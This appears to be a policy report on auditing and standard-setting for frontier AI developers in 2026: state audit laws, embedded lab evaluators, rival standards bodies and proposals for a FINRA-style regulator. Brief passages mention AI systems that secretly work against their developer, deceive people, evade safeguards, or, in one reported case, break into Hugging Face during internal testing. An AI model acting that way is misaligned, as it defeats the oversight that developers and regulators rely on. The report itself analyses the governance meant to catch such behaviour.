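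Hadfield and Clark's plan depends on compulsion and government-set outcomes, and the law provides neither. It does require the agency to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups could begin to develop a common standard, though only the verifiers would have any duty connected with it.

Under a companion law, AB 1405, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the AI controls a company needs in order to comply with state law must first register with the same agency, starting in January 2029. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work or seeking a job with the client during the audit. A person who worked on the subject of the audit for the client must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the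 audit, but the final version dropped this.

The law does require auditors to report anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in their evidence or access. They must also keep their supporting documents for ten years, which would let an investigator reconstruct a failed audit.

AB 1405 lets the agency investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register, but it does not set up regular inspections. A careless auditor may therefore go unnoticed until something goes wrong, because the developer has little reason to complain about an easy audit. Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

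### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois went further in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It uses the same definition of a large developer as California's SB 53. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) calls the Illinois act the first American law to require someone other than the AI company to check the company's safety claims.

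The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, explains any important departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably needed, including unredacted documents, though it can make the auditor read them on site and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, and $3 million is less than two hours' revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

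The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year.

It is also unclear what the auditors will measure developers against. Like SB 53, the law requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets the developer set the danger thresholds. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits will check whether companies comply with their own standards.

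This could punish the more careful company. Suppose one developer promises 20 specific tests before each release and misses one, while another promises only "appropriate testing". The auditor may report a failure at the first and give the second a clean report, even if the second did a quarter as much work. The first would then have good reason to promise less in its framework the following year.

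The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants already use "generally accepted auditing standards" for their rules on auditing financial statements, which cover matters such as planning and evidence but not how to judge a test for biological weapons. The profession's attestation standards fit better because they apply to subjects other than financial statements. They require criteria clear enough for different auditors to reach similar conclusions. "We ran the cyber test before release" meets that requirement, while "we applied appropriate safeguards" probably does not. An accounting firm that took the requirement seriously might refuse to give an opinion on a vague framework, which would put useful pressure on developers to be specific.

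Accounting firms know how to audit a company's controls but need people who understand frontier models, while specialist evaluators understand the models but need auditing expertise. The Illinois act bars auditors only from having a financial interest, though Malackowski and Malackowski believe it rules out many specialist evaluators because of their research relationships with developers. The two men run an AI assurance company and would gain from a new audit profession, but they are right that Illinois has created no body to license or discipline auditors. The act also doesn't assign anyone to write audit criteria or inspect auditors' work.

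### Evaluators inside the labs

The developers have separately begun an experiment with embedded evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Outside evaluators had usually tested a model shortly before its release. An embedded evaluator could watch the training, talk to the staff and find out why a model misbehaved.

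Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Andersen was in a similar position when it earned more from Enron for other services than for auditing it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab. Anthropic has also discussed trials with non-profits that would cover their own costs, and acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding, access and reporting.

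The two companies then argued with evaluators over who would control publication. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". Yet unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. The companies have reason to worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival, but redactions could remove important evidence about safety.

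Around the same time, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the firings may make other employees more nervous about talking to evaluators.

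On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. It presented them as part of its commitments under the White House accord, in which six companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that quotes the terms at length, shows how much they differ:

| Organization | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
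| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

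Apollo's publication terms are fairly good. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

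The evaluators have much less access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved, and none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that evaluators can ask to talk to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

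That is a reasonable defense of a first trial, and OpenAI let these organizations in voluntarily. Apollo and METR may well find problems that an outside test would miss. But as thezvi notes, none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which Illinois will require an auditor to do from 2028.

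## Overlapping AI standards and how rival sustainability standards were merged

An auditor assessing an AI company can already choose from several sets of standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists nine standards bodies and related groups that the company takes part in. They range from the international standards organizations to a coalition that tracks where digital images come from. A developer with 20 engineers could hardly send people to all nine, and a customer who receives certificates under three different standards may not know how they compare.

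Sustainability reporting also had overlapping standards until 2022, when several rival standard-setters merged. Others stayed out, for reasons that also apply to AI. American and international accounting boards spent more than a decade trying to write common rules and only partly succeeded, but regulators on both sides found a way to accommodate the differences.

### The bodies writing AI standards

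The six efforts below matter most to AI developers and their customers.

| Body | What it produces | Who decides | Legal effect | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI committee of ISO and IEC, the international standards organizations | International standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI | National standards bodies, with one vote per country | None, unless a law or contract refers to them | 42001 has been available since 2023, and companies can seek certification |
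| NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A risk framework, guidance and tests of models | The agency, usually after public comment | Voluntary for private companies | The risk framework dates from 2023; CAISI tests models by agreement with developers |
| AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organizations | Standards for the EU's AI Act | National standards bodies, with votes weighted by country | A presumption that the company complies, once the European Commission lists the standard | A quality-management standard took effect in October; others are still drafts |
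| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Commitments on transparency, copyright and safety | Independent experts drafted it; the Commission and member states approved it | Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act | In use since 2025 |
| MLCommons | Tests of AI systems | Companies and researchers in working groups | None | Its AILuminate test grades chatbots on 12 kinds of harm |
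| Appia Foundation | Criteria for checking AI systems against existing rules | Member companies in working groups | None | Launched in June; members are drafting the criteria |

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, meaning it covers how a company runs its AI work rather than how well its systems perform. A certified company may therefore still sell a model that gives dangerous advice. To get a certificate, a company hires an outside certifier to check that it has made someone responsible for AI risks, assesses those risks and reviews its own procedures. Checking a company, product or system against a standard is called conformity assessment.

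MLCommons, by contrast, evaluates the chatbot and not the company that built it. Its AILuminate test grades a chatbot from poor to excellent on its answers to thousands of prompts. NIST both advises companies on managing risk and tests models. OpenAI says tests by CAISI and its British counterpart led to concrete improvements in its systems.

Only the European standards have a direct effect in law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard against the AI Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed, or "harmonised", standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that it meets the matching part of the law unless evidence shows otherwise. A company can also comply in its own way, but it then has to show that its method is good enough. FASB has stronger backing,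 because a publicly traded American company can't choose a different set of accounting rules.

One of the first of these standards, EN 18286, covers quality management for high-risk AI systems, such as tools that help decide who gets a loan or a job. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EVS, the Estonian standards body, describes it as a building block for a larger set of standards that will include risk management, cybersecurity and logging. Companies have some time to prepare because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

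The European committee had fallen well behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an emergency procedure that let the committee skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation of national members went well. The committee would leave comments from that consultation for the next version. The law firm CMS reported that a smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts, and that several committee members feared the changes would undermine consensus. According to a European Ombudsman document, an outside group repeatedly questioned the Commission about the standards bodies' transparency rules and the mix of experts on the committee.

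The shortcut is defensible, since companies with legal duties are probably better off with an imperfect standard than with none. But if an expert spots a serious mistake in a draft, it may not be corrected until the next version, and companies will already be relying on the first.

None of this does much to help an auditor in Illinois assess a frontier developer. EN 18286 is for high-risk systems, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI, and AILuminate tests ordinary chatbot answers. The EU code comes closest, because its safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

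### One faulty lending tool under three sets of rules

Incident reporting shows how much these documents repeat each other. Suppose a software vendor sells banks a tool that uses a large developer's AI model to judge loan applications. The vendor discovers that the tool has been rejecting qualified applicants because of their ethnicity, and traces the fault to the model.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor should have a plan for telling its users about incidents. It would use this plan to inform the banks, but could decide how quickly to do so. The vendor could even have left this control out if it had a documented reason.

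EN 18286 is meant to satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, which the maker would have to report to a national regulator within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

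If the developer signed the EU code, it must separately report the same fault to the Commission's AI Office, also within 15 days. The code has an extra category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model, which the developer must report within five days.

Two companies would therefore report the same fault to the banks, a national regulator and the AI Office, in three formats. Most of the work behind the reports is the same, because all three documents require someone to record the incident, investigate it and keep the evidence. The different deadlines are inconvenient, but a company can meet them all by following the shortest. A common form would remove most of the duplication.

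Risk assessment is harder to reconcile. A company that follows 42001 must consider how its AI affects people, but it sets its own criteria for which risks to accept. Suppose the vendor could fix the unfair rejections for $2 million and expects to lose only $500,000 in business if it doesn't. Under 42001, the vendor could record the risk, explain why it was acceptable and perhaps keep its certificate. The AI Act would require the vendor to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights through better design as far as technically feasible, so it could not leave the fault in place merely because fixing it would cost more than the lost business.

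This is the main reason Europe did not simply adopt 42001. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, published in the newsletter adamleonsmith, calls the quality-management standard "home-grown" and notes that it defines quality in terms of compliance. The committee has also written its own risk standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went to national members as a draft in May. A vendor that sells worldwide may end up with two risk assessments of the same tool that reach different conclusions, and a common form would not reconcile them.

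### What the Appia Foundation is building

The Appia Foundation aims to reduce this duplication without writing another set of rules. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, launched it in June 2026 with 13 members. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip designer Arm supply AI models or the technology to run them. Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens use AI in their products and services. Nemko tests and certifies products, Naaia sells compliance software, and Armilla AI insures AI systems. Anthropic, Amazon and Meta were not among the founders.

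Appia's members are writing specifications in two layers. The first sets out what a company has to do, drawing on existing laws, contracts and standards, and the second how an assessor checks it. For the lending tool, the first layer might require the bank to be able to explain every rejection. Under the second, the assessor might pick 200 rejected applications at random and ask the bank to explain each one. According to Nemko Digital (2026), the specifications must also define which part of a system the assessor is examining and which company is responsible for it.

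The most useful idea is what Appia calls "evidence pass-through", in which each company would answer only for the part it controls. The developer would show that it had tested its model against attempts to extract personal data. The vendor would rely on that evidence and show that it had tested the finished lending tool for unfair rejections. The bank would rely on both and show that its staff review difficult cases and keep proper records.

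This could save a lot of work. If the developer's tests take 300 hours and 50 vendors build on the model, the vendors would spend 15,000 hours repeating them. The vendors might not even be able to repeat them, because only the developer has full access to the model.

Accountants have used a similar method for decades. A company that runs payroll for hundreds of employers hires one auditor to examine its controls, and the employers' own auditors rely on the report. The report also lists the controls that each employer must have for the payroll company's controls to work, such as checking who is allowed to change a salary. Appia's specifications would need a similar list, so that a bank could see how the developer had assumed customers would use its model.

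Evidence about a model can also go out of date much faster than evidence about payroll. Further training by the vendor on past loan decisions can weaken safeguards that the developer tested, and the developer may release a replacement version a month later. Evidence would therefore have to include the model version and test conditions, and expire when either changed, as Brundage and colleagues proposed for audits. Reusing evidence also spreads mistakes. If each of the 50 vendors has 20 banks as customers, one careless test by the developer could mislead 1,000 banks.

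Insurers want different evidence. Dawson (2026), in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, writes that an insurer has to estimate how likely each failure is and how much it would cost, and can't do so from a benchmark score or a written policy. Armilla could not use the developer's privacy tests to estimate how often the bank's lending tool will wrongly reject an applicant. Armilla sells AI insurance and would profit from better evidence, but this gives it a reason to want accurate tests, whereas a vendor may only want to pass them.

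### Who controls Appia and who accepts its criteria

The companies that Appia's criteria will apply to are also writing them. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* points this out, but also credits the Linux Foundation with providing neutral ground where no single company is in charge. Appia's membership is more balanced than the Frontier Model Forum's because it includes banks' suppliers, manufacturers and insurers, which lose money when an AI system fails. The foundation also plans an advisory board with people from universities, governments and civil society, but advisers do not write the specifications.

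Appia cannot decide whether a company complies with the law. It describes meeting its criteria as "a technical result, not a legal status", and leaves the legal question to whoever enforces the law. A bank could therefore assemble evidence from all three companies in the chain and still have its regulator ask for something else. Appia's steering committee has not decided whether Appia will run its own certification schemes or only write criteria for others to use.

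According to Nemko's account of the launch, detailed specifications were due in August 2026, but there is little public sign of them so far. No regulator appears to have accepted Appia's criteria either. Appia has gained new members, including the security company OPAQUE (2026) in July, and one of its working groups focuses on the EU AI Act. If that group's criteria closely match the harmonised standards, European regulators may find them useful. Members could also create demand for Appia's criteria, for example if Siemens or Mastercard asked its AI suppliers to meet them.

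In August the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would host a second project in the same area. TRACE is a specification for tamper-resistant records of what an AI agent ran, which policies applied and which tools it used. OPAQUE and Microsoft support both projects. TRACE is further along, with a published specification and nearly 135,000 software downloads in ten weeks, though downloads don't show that any auditor relies on it. The two could complement each other, because a TRACE record could prove which version of a model the bank used, and Appia's criteria could help an assessor judge whether that version was acceptable. But they come from separate groups, and no one is required to make them compatible.

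### How the sustainability bodies merged

By 2020, half a dozen organizations had different ideas about how a large company should report on environmental and social issues. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), founded in 1997, wrote standards on how a company affects the world. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) wrote separate standards for 77 industries, covering the issues that could affect a company's finances. The International Integrated Reporting Council promoted a single report that combined financial and other information. The Climate Disclosure Standards Board had a framework for including climate information in annual reports, and CDP sent companies questionnaires on behalf of investors. A task force set up by the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, had published recommendations on climate risk.

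A brewery in a dry region might have used GRI's standards to report how much water it took from the local river, and SASB's to report the risk that a shortage would stop production. It might also have answered overlapping questions from CDP in a third format.

The bodies merged in stages:

- In September 2020, CDP, GRI, SASB, the Climate Disclosure Standards Board and the International Integrated Reporting Council announced that they would work toward a common system.
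- In June 2021, SASB and the International Integrated Reporting Council combined to form the Value Reporting Foundation.
- In November 2021, the IFRS Foundation, the non-profit behind international accounting standards, announced the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) at the UN climate conference in Glasgow.
- In 2022 the ISSB's parent absorbed the Climate Disclosure Standards Board in January and the Value Reporting Foundation in August.
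- In June 2023, the ISSB issued its first two standards, one on general requirements and one on climate.

Much of the pressure to merge came from investors, who could not compare companies that used different standards. In January 2020 BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, asked the companies it invested in to use SASB's standards and the task force's recommendations. No government ordered the merger, and none had authority over all these standards organizations.

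The SEC and its foreign counterparts belong to the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which also wanted one global set of sustainability standards and supported having the IFRS Foundation write it. IOSCO can't make its members adopt a standard, but they can write one it endorses into their own rules. After it endorsed international accounting standards in 2000, the EU and many other governments made companies use them. The EU was also preparing its own sustainability standards, so a voluntary body that did nothing risked losing its users to mandatory standards.

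The bodies that joined gave up different things. The Climate Disclosure Standards Board and the Value Reporting Foundation stopped existing as separate organizations and handed over their technical work. SASB's board lost control of its standards, but companies that follow the ISSB's general standard must still consider those standards when deciding what to report. The task force disbanded in 2023, after the ISSB had built its climate standard on the task force's recommendations. CDP stayed independent but aligned its climate questions with that standard.

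The merger was easier because these bodies largely agreed on how to measure emissions. Most already relied on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method for counting emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so a company that switched frameworks could keep much of its data. AI developers have no common unit for measuring the danger a model poses.

### Why GRI and the EU kept their own standards

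GRI writes for a wider audience than the ISSB. The ISSB's standards cover sustainability issues that could reasonably be expected to affect a company's prospects, such as its cash flow or borrowing costs. GRI's standards cover a company's significant effects on people and the environment, whether or not investors lose money. If a mine dries up a village's wells but faces no lawsuit, protest or trouble with its permits, it should report the damage under GRI's standards but might not have to under the ISSB's. To merge, GRI would have had to give up its main purpose.

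The EU wanted both kinds of information, an approach known as double materiality. It also wanted to decide for itself what European companies had to disclose, because it used reporting as part of its climate and social policy. A 2022 law required large companies to report under European standards. The EU adopted the first set in 2023, a month after the ISSB issued its own.

The three standard-setters have tried to make their standards work together instead. In 2024 the ISSB and the EU published guidance showing companies where the two sets of climate requirements match. In 2025 GRI agreed to accept emissions figures prepared under the ISSB's climate standard. A company can now measure its emissions once and use the figures in both its ISSB and GRI reports, but it still has to answer GRI's other questions.

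By June 2025, the IFRS Foundation counted 36 jurisdictions using the ISSB's standards or completing plans to introduce them. Of the 17 it had examined in detail, 14 intended to adopt the standards in full. Australia began requiring climate reports from its largest companies in 2025. Brazil chose 2026 as the starting year for listed companies, and Japan planned to begin with its largest listed companies in the financial year ending in March 2027.

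The merger gave governments a common standard, but not all of them have adopted it. The two biggest gaps are the United States and the EU. The SEC adopted its own climate rule in March 2024, suspended it a month later after lawsuits, and stopped defending it in court in 2025. The EU kept its own standards, but its negotiators agreed in December 2025 to apply them to far fewer companies, only those with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual revenue.

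### American and international accounting rules

The IFRS Foundation's older board, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), had already tried to align its rules with FASB's. At a meeting in Norwalk, Connecticut, in 2002, the two boards pledged to make their standards fully compatible as soon as practicable. They remained separate, so each had to approve every common rule through its own procedures and answer to its own critics.

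One of their important successes came in 2014, when they issued nearly identical standards on when a company can count a sale as revenue, a question that affects almost every business. But they failed to agree on how banks should account for bad loans, even though after the 2008 financial crisis both wanted banks to record losses earlier.

A bank that makes $100 million of new loans might expect to lose $1 million from defaults in the first year and $5 million over the life of the loans. Under FASB's rule, the bank records the full $5 million immediately, while under the IASB's it starts with $1 million and records lifetime losses only on loans that have become significantly riskier. FASB wanted investors to see all the expected losses at once. The IASB thought this would make new loans look worse than they were, because the bank had already allowed for some defaults when it set the interest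 rate.

The SEC also considered moving American companies to the international rules and proposed a timetable in 2008. Its staff finished studying the idea in 2012 without recommending it, and the SEC never made the change. Companies worried about the cost, and the SEC would have had to rely on a board over which it had much less influence than over FASB.

Mutual recognition let regulators deal with the remaining differences without first settling the argument over bad loans. Each side kept its own rules but accepted work done under the other's. Until 2007, foreign companies listed in New York had to recalculate their profits under American rules. That year the SEC dropped this requirement for companies that follow the IASB's standards as the board wrote them. A year later the EU decided to accept accounts prepared under American rules from American companies listed in Europe.

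Mutual recognition is easier to undo than a merger. In September 2025 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, warned that the SEC might have to review its 2007 decision if the IASB did not get full and stable funding. He was concerned that the IFRS Foundation's sustainability work would distract it from accounting.

### Which AI efforts could merge

The sustainability bodies that merged mostly wrote for investors. Among the AI efforts, Appia and TRACE look like the best candidates for a merger, because they have the same host and some of the same supporters, and both want customers to be able to check a supplier's claims. The Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak scale could also fit well with the jailbreak-resistance test that MLCommons has been developing. An assessor could use the test to measure how often jailbreaks work against a model and the scale to rate how dangerous the successful ones are.

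The international and European committees already share some work. Longstanding agreements let the European organizations adopt international standards as their own, and adamleonsmith mentions a joint draft that is going through both systems. The committees could combine more of their technical standards, such as those on how to keep logs. They are unlikely to agree on a single risk standard, because the European one has to fit the AI Act, and countries outside the EU have no reason to accept the Act's legal definitions.

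Appia's criteria should not absorb those for catastrophic risks either. A bank cares whether its lending tool works and obeys the law, but it has little reason to check whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. Most of the people at risk are not customers, just as the villagers near the mine are not investors. If customers paid for a merged body and decided its priorities, it might neglect the tests that matter most to everyone else.

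### Where mutual recognition is more realistic

Governments can't merge their legal requirements as easily as non-profits can merge their frameworks. The EU will not let NIST decide what the AI Act means, and Congress is unlikely to let a European committee write American safety rules. Governments could still accept each other's results in one of two ways.

One way to deal with overlapping standards is to treat the other side's rules as good enough, as the SEC and the EU did with accounting rules. For AI, this would require each government to trust the other's judgment about how much danger is acceptable. A second way is to accept the other side's testers while keeping one's own rules. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, for example, approved American laboratories can check telecommunications equipment against European requirements, so the manufacturer doesn't have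 to ship it to Europe for another test.

The second method would suit frontier AI better. An American evaluator could test OpenAI's model in San Francisco to the standard the EU code requires and send the results to the AI Office. If the evaluator recorded 1,000 attempts to break into a test network, officials in Brussels and Sacramento could use the same records and reach different conclusions about whether the model needed more safeguards. Dawson expects several assessment schemes to coexist and wants a common basis for comparing them. Each government would first have to know the evaluator was competent and independent, but the United States has no body that licenses AI evaluators.

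The European Commission has the most power to make AI standards converge, because it decides which ones give companies a presumption of conformity with European law. Appia's criteria could become far more important if the European committee adopted them and the Commission then listed the resulting standard. The criteria would first have to meet the requirements of European law, which would probably make them stricter than a voluntary group would choose.

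No American agency has comparable authority over AI. OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI and a network of national institutions that recognize each other's evidence. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could be a starting point for that network. Its endorsement carries less weight than IOSCO's, though, because AI institutes such as CAISI mostly test and advise, while securities regulators write binding rules.

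Large customers could help Appia as BlackRock helped SASB, by asking every supplier for the same evidence. For catastrophic risks, the states are better placed to apply pressure. California's and Illinois's AI laws already refer to industry standards or best practices but don't name any. If both named the same testing standard, every large developer operating in either state would have to use it, and the bodies competing to write one would have a strong reason to combine their work.

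## The 2026 proposals and the labs' attempt to form a standards body

No existing standards body decides whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. In the summer of 2026 the US government tried to decide case by case. After Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Thomas observed that neither the developers nor, it seemed, the government thought this improvised approach was working.

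Developers, officials and outside experts proposed permanent bodies to replace it, most modeled on FINRA. By early December no such body appeared to be operating. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one without government oversight, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

### Demis Hassabis's plan

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief executive at the time, published his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on July 14. He argued that competition between companies and between countries was driving AI ahead faster than anyone could understand it, and proposed that the United States create a standards body under federal oversight. The body would need a lot of money, probably most of it from industry, to hire leading researchers and pay for the computing power to run large tests. Its board would include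 independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and a model that scored above set thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", even if it came from abroad or anyone could download it. Models below the thresholds would be exempt, which would spare most startups and universities. Using benchmarks avoids arguments over how to count training compute, but makes a developer's duties depend on how the body runs its tests. If one threshold were 80% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would exceed it with one harness but not the other.

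At first, developers would voluntarily share their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on matters of national security. It would also look for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would help write the early tests, which the body might update every quarter. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

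Once the tests proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis thought this requirement could follow quickly, and told Axios he wanted the body running before the end of 2026. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The essay doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If the board decided, its industry members would have a reason to keep asking for better tests. The phrase "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could hand over a model three days before release and claim to have taken part. Hassabis expects the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, which might attract companies to the scheme, but a company would earn the title for its model's capability rather than its safety.

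A review just before release would also come too late for some dangers. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them internally. Thomas would therefore require safety tests for models that a developer uses only internally, and Nguyen and colleagues would guarantee evaluators access to such models.

Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August but remains chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He says he will spend more time on policy. He can now argue for his plan more freely, but he is less able to commit Google to it.

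### The plans from Google, Bessent, Amodei and Altman

Google had already proposed a FINRA-style body, called a "FARO", in a June white paper. Like Hassabis, Google wanted the rules to cover foreign models. In the long run, it wanted each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. A Japanese model that passed Japan's tests could then be sold in the United States without a second review. The American government would have to trust Japan's judgment about acceptable risk as well as its tests.

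Days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal for an independent regulator of frontier AI, modeled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal. The SEC has more experience supervising private regulators than any other agency, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

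Dario Amodei has proposed a government agency modeled on aviation regulation instead. The Federal Aviation Administration has to certify a new airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, and the agency can ground the plane later. It grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI agency with the same powers could block a model's release or withdraw it from sale without waiting for an industry body to act.

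The 737 MAX also shows that a government agency can depend too much on the companies it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the work to certify the aircraft. An AI agency would be under pressure to do the same, because most people who understand frontier models work for the developers.

Sam Altman has called for an international forum. In September he told the UN Security Council that frontier AI needed both national and international standards, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A forum could help countries agree on tests, but it would depend on national authorities to make developers take them, so it would add to an American standards body rather than replace one.

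### Mark Thomas's design

Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, first proposed a self-regulator for AI in April and published a much more detailed design in July. Any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations would have to join. The government supervisor would set this threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. Thomas doesn't trust the members with this decision because they could change the threshold to suit themselves. The supervisor could also designate a company for membership if it had clearly arranged its business to avoid the rules.

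Members would elect the industry representatives on the board, so no developer would have a guaranteed seat, although each founder might get one for a transitional period. Independent governors would outnumber the industry representatives by two or three. Terms would be staggered and last more than four years, and only the board could remove a governor. Thomas sees this as important protection from politics now that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

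A new independent governor would need the support of most industry governors and most independent governors, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Thomas wants people whom the industry respects, but this rule gives the industry a lot of power over who oversees it. On a board with seven independent governors and five from industry, any three industry governors could block a candidate. If they blocked the replacements for two independent governors who had left, the board would be split five to five. The law would need to say who fills a seat when the two groups can't agree.

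The money would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. A 0.1% levy on $300 billion of sales would raise $300 million, enough to pay 150 engineers for a year and leave $150 million for computing and other costs. By the same estimate, the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in fiscal 2025 would have paid for three engineers.

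A developer could not threaten to withhold a levy that it did not pay directly. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power and also build frontier models, so they would provide much of the money. A developer that trained its models in its own data centers might claim that it sold no computing power, so the levy would have to cover a company's own use as well as its sales.

The supervisor could ask the body for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. This combines FERC's power to demand a standard with the SEC's power to rewrite one. For example, the supervisor might give the body 90 days to propose a rule on monitoring AI agents. If the proposal covered only agents that work for customers, the supervisor could issue its own rule also covering agents in training and tests. The supervisor would have to stay within the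 body's subject matter, give reasons and defend the rule against any court challenge.

Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI, the federal center that already tests frontier models, as OpenAI had suggested. It would stay in the Commerce Department but outside NIST, which would keep working on voluntary standards. The Commerce Department is an awkward choice because it traditionally promotes American industry. Thomas argues that any supervisor would now follow the politics of the party in power, so technical expertise matters more.

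The body's examiners would inspect how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. A developer that fell short might have to do extra tests or monitor its models more closely. The supervisor would handle the most serious violations, and could respond by suspending a model or imposing a large fine. This division should help in court, because the body could not close a firm by itself. But the body's employees would still start most investigations, an arrangement the Fifth Circuit found unacceptable in horse racing.

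Thomas also wants each developer to appoint safety officers, who would form a committee with direct access to the board. The standards body could require officers to get a license from it before they approve safety tests. An officer who signed a false report would risk losing the license and being unable to do the same job at another developer. Licensed safety officers could be the start of a profession like accounting.

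Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote on them. Cloud companies and resellers could not offer a foreign developer's closed model in the United States until the body had certified it. The supervisor would keep a register of open-weight models that had passed its tests, and public money would pay for the first test. A company that used one of these models would have to confirm, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards or made the model more dangerous.

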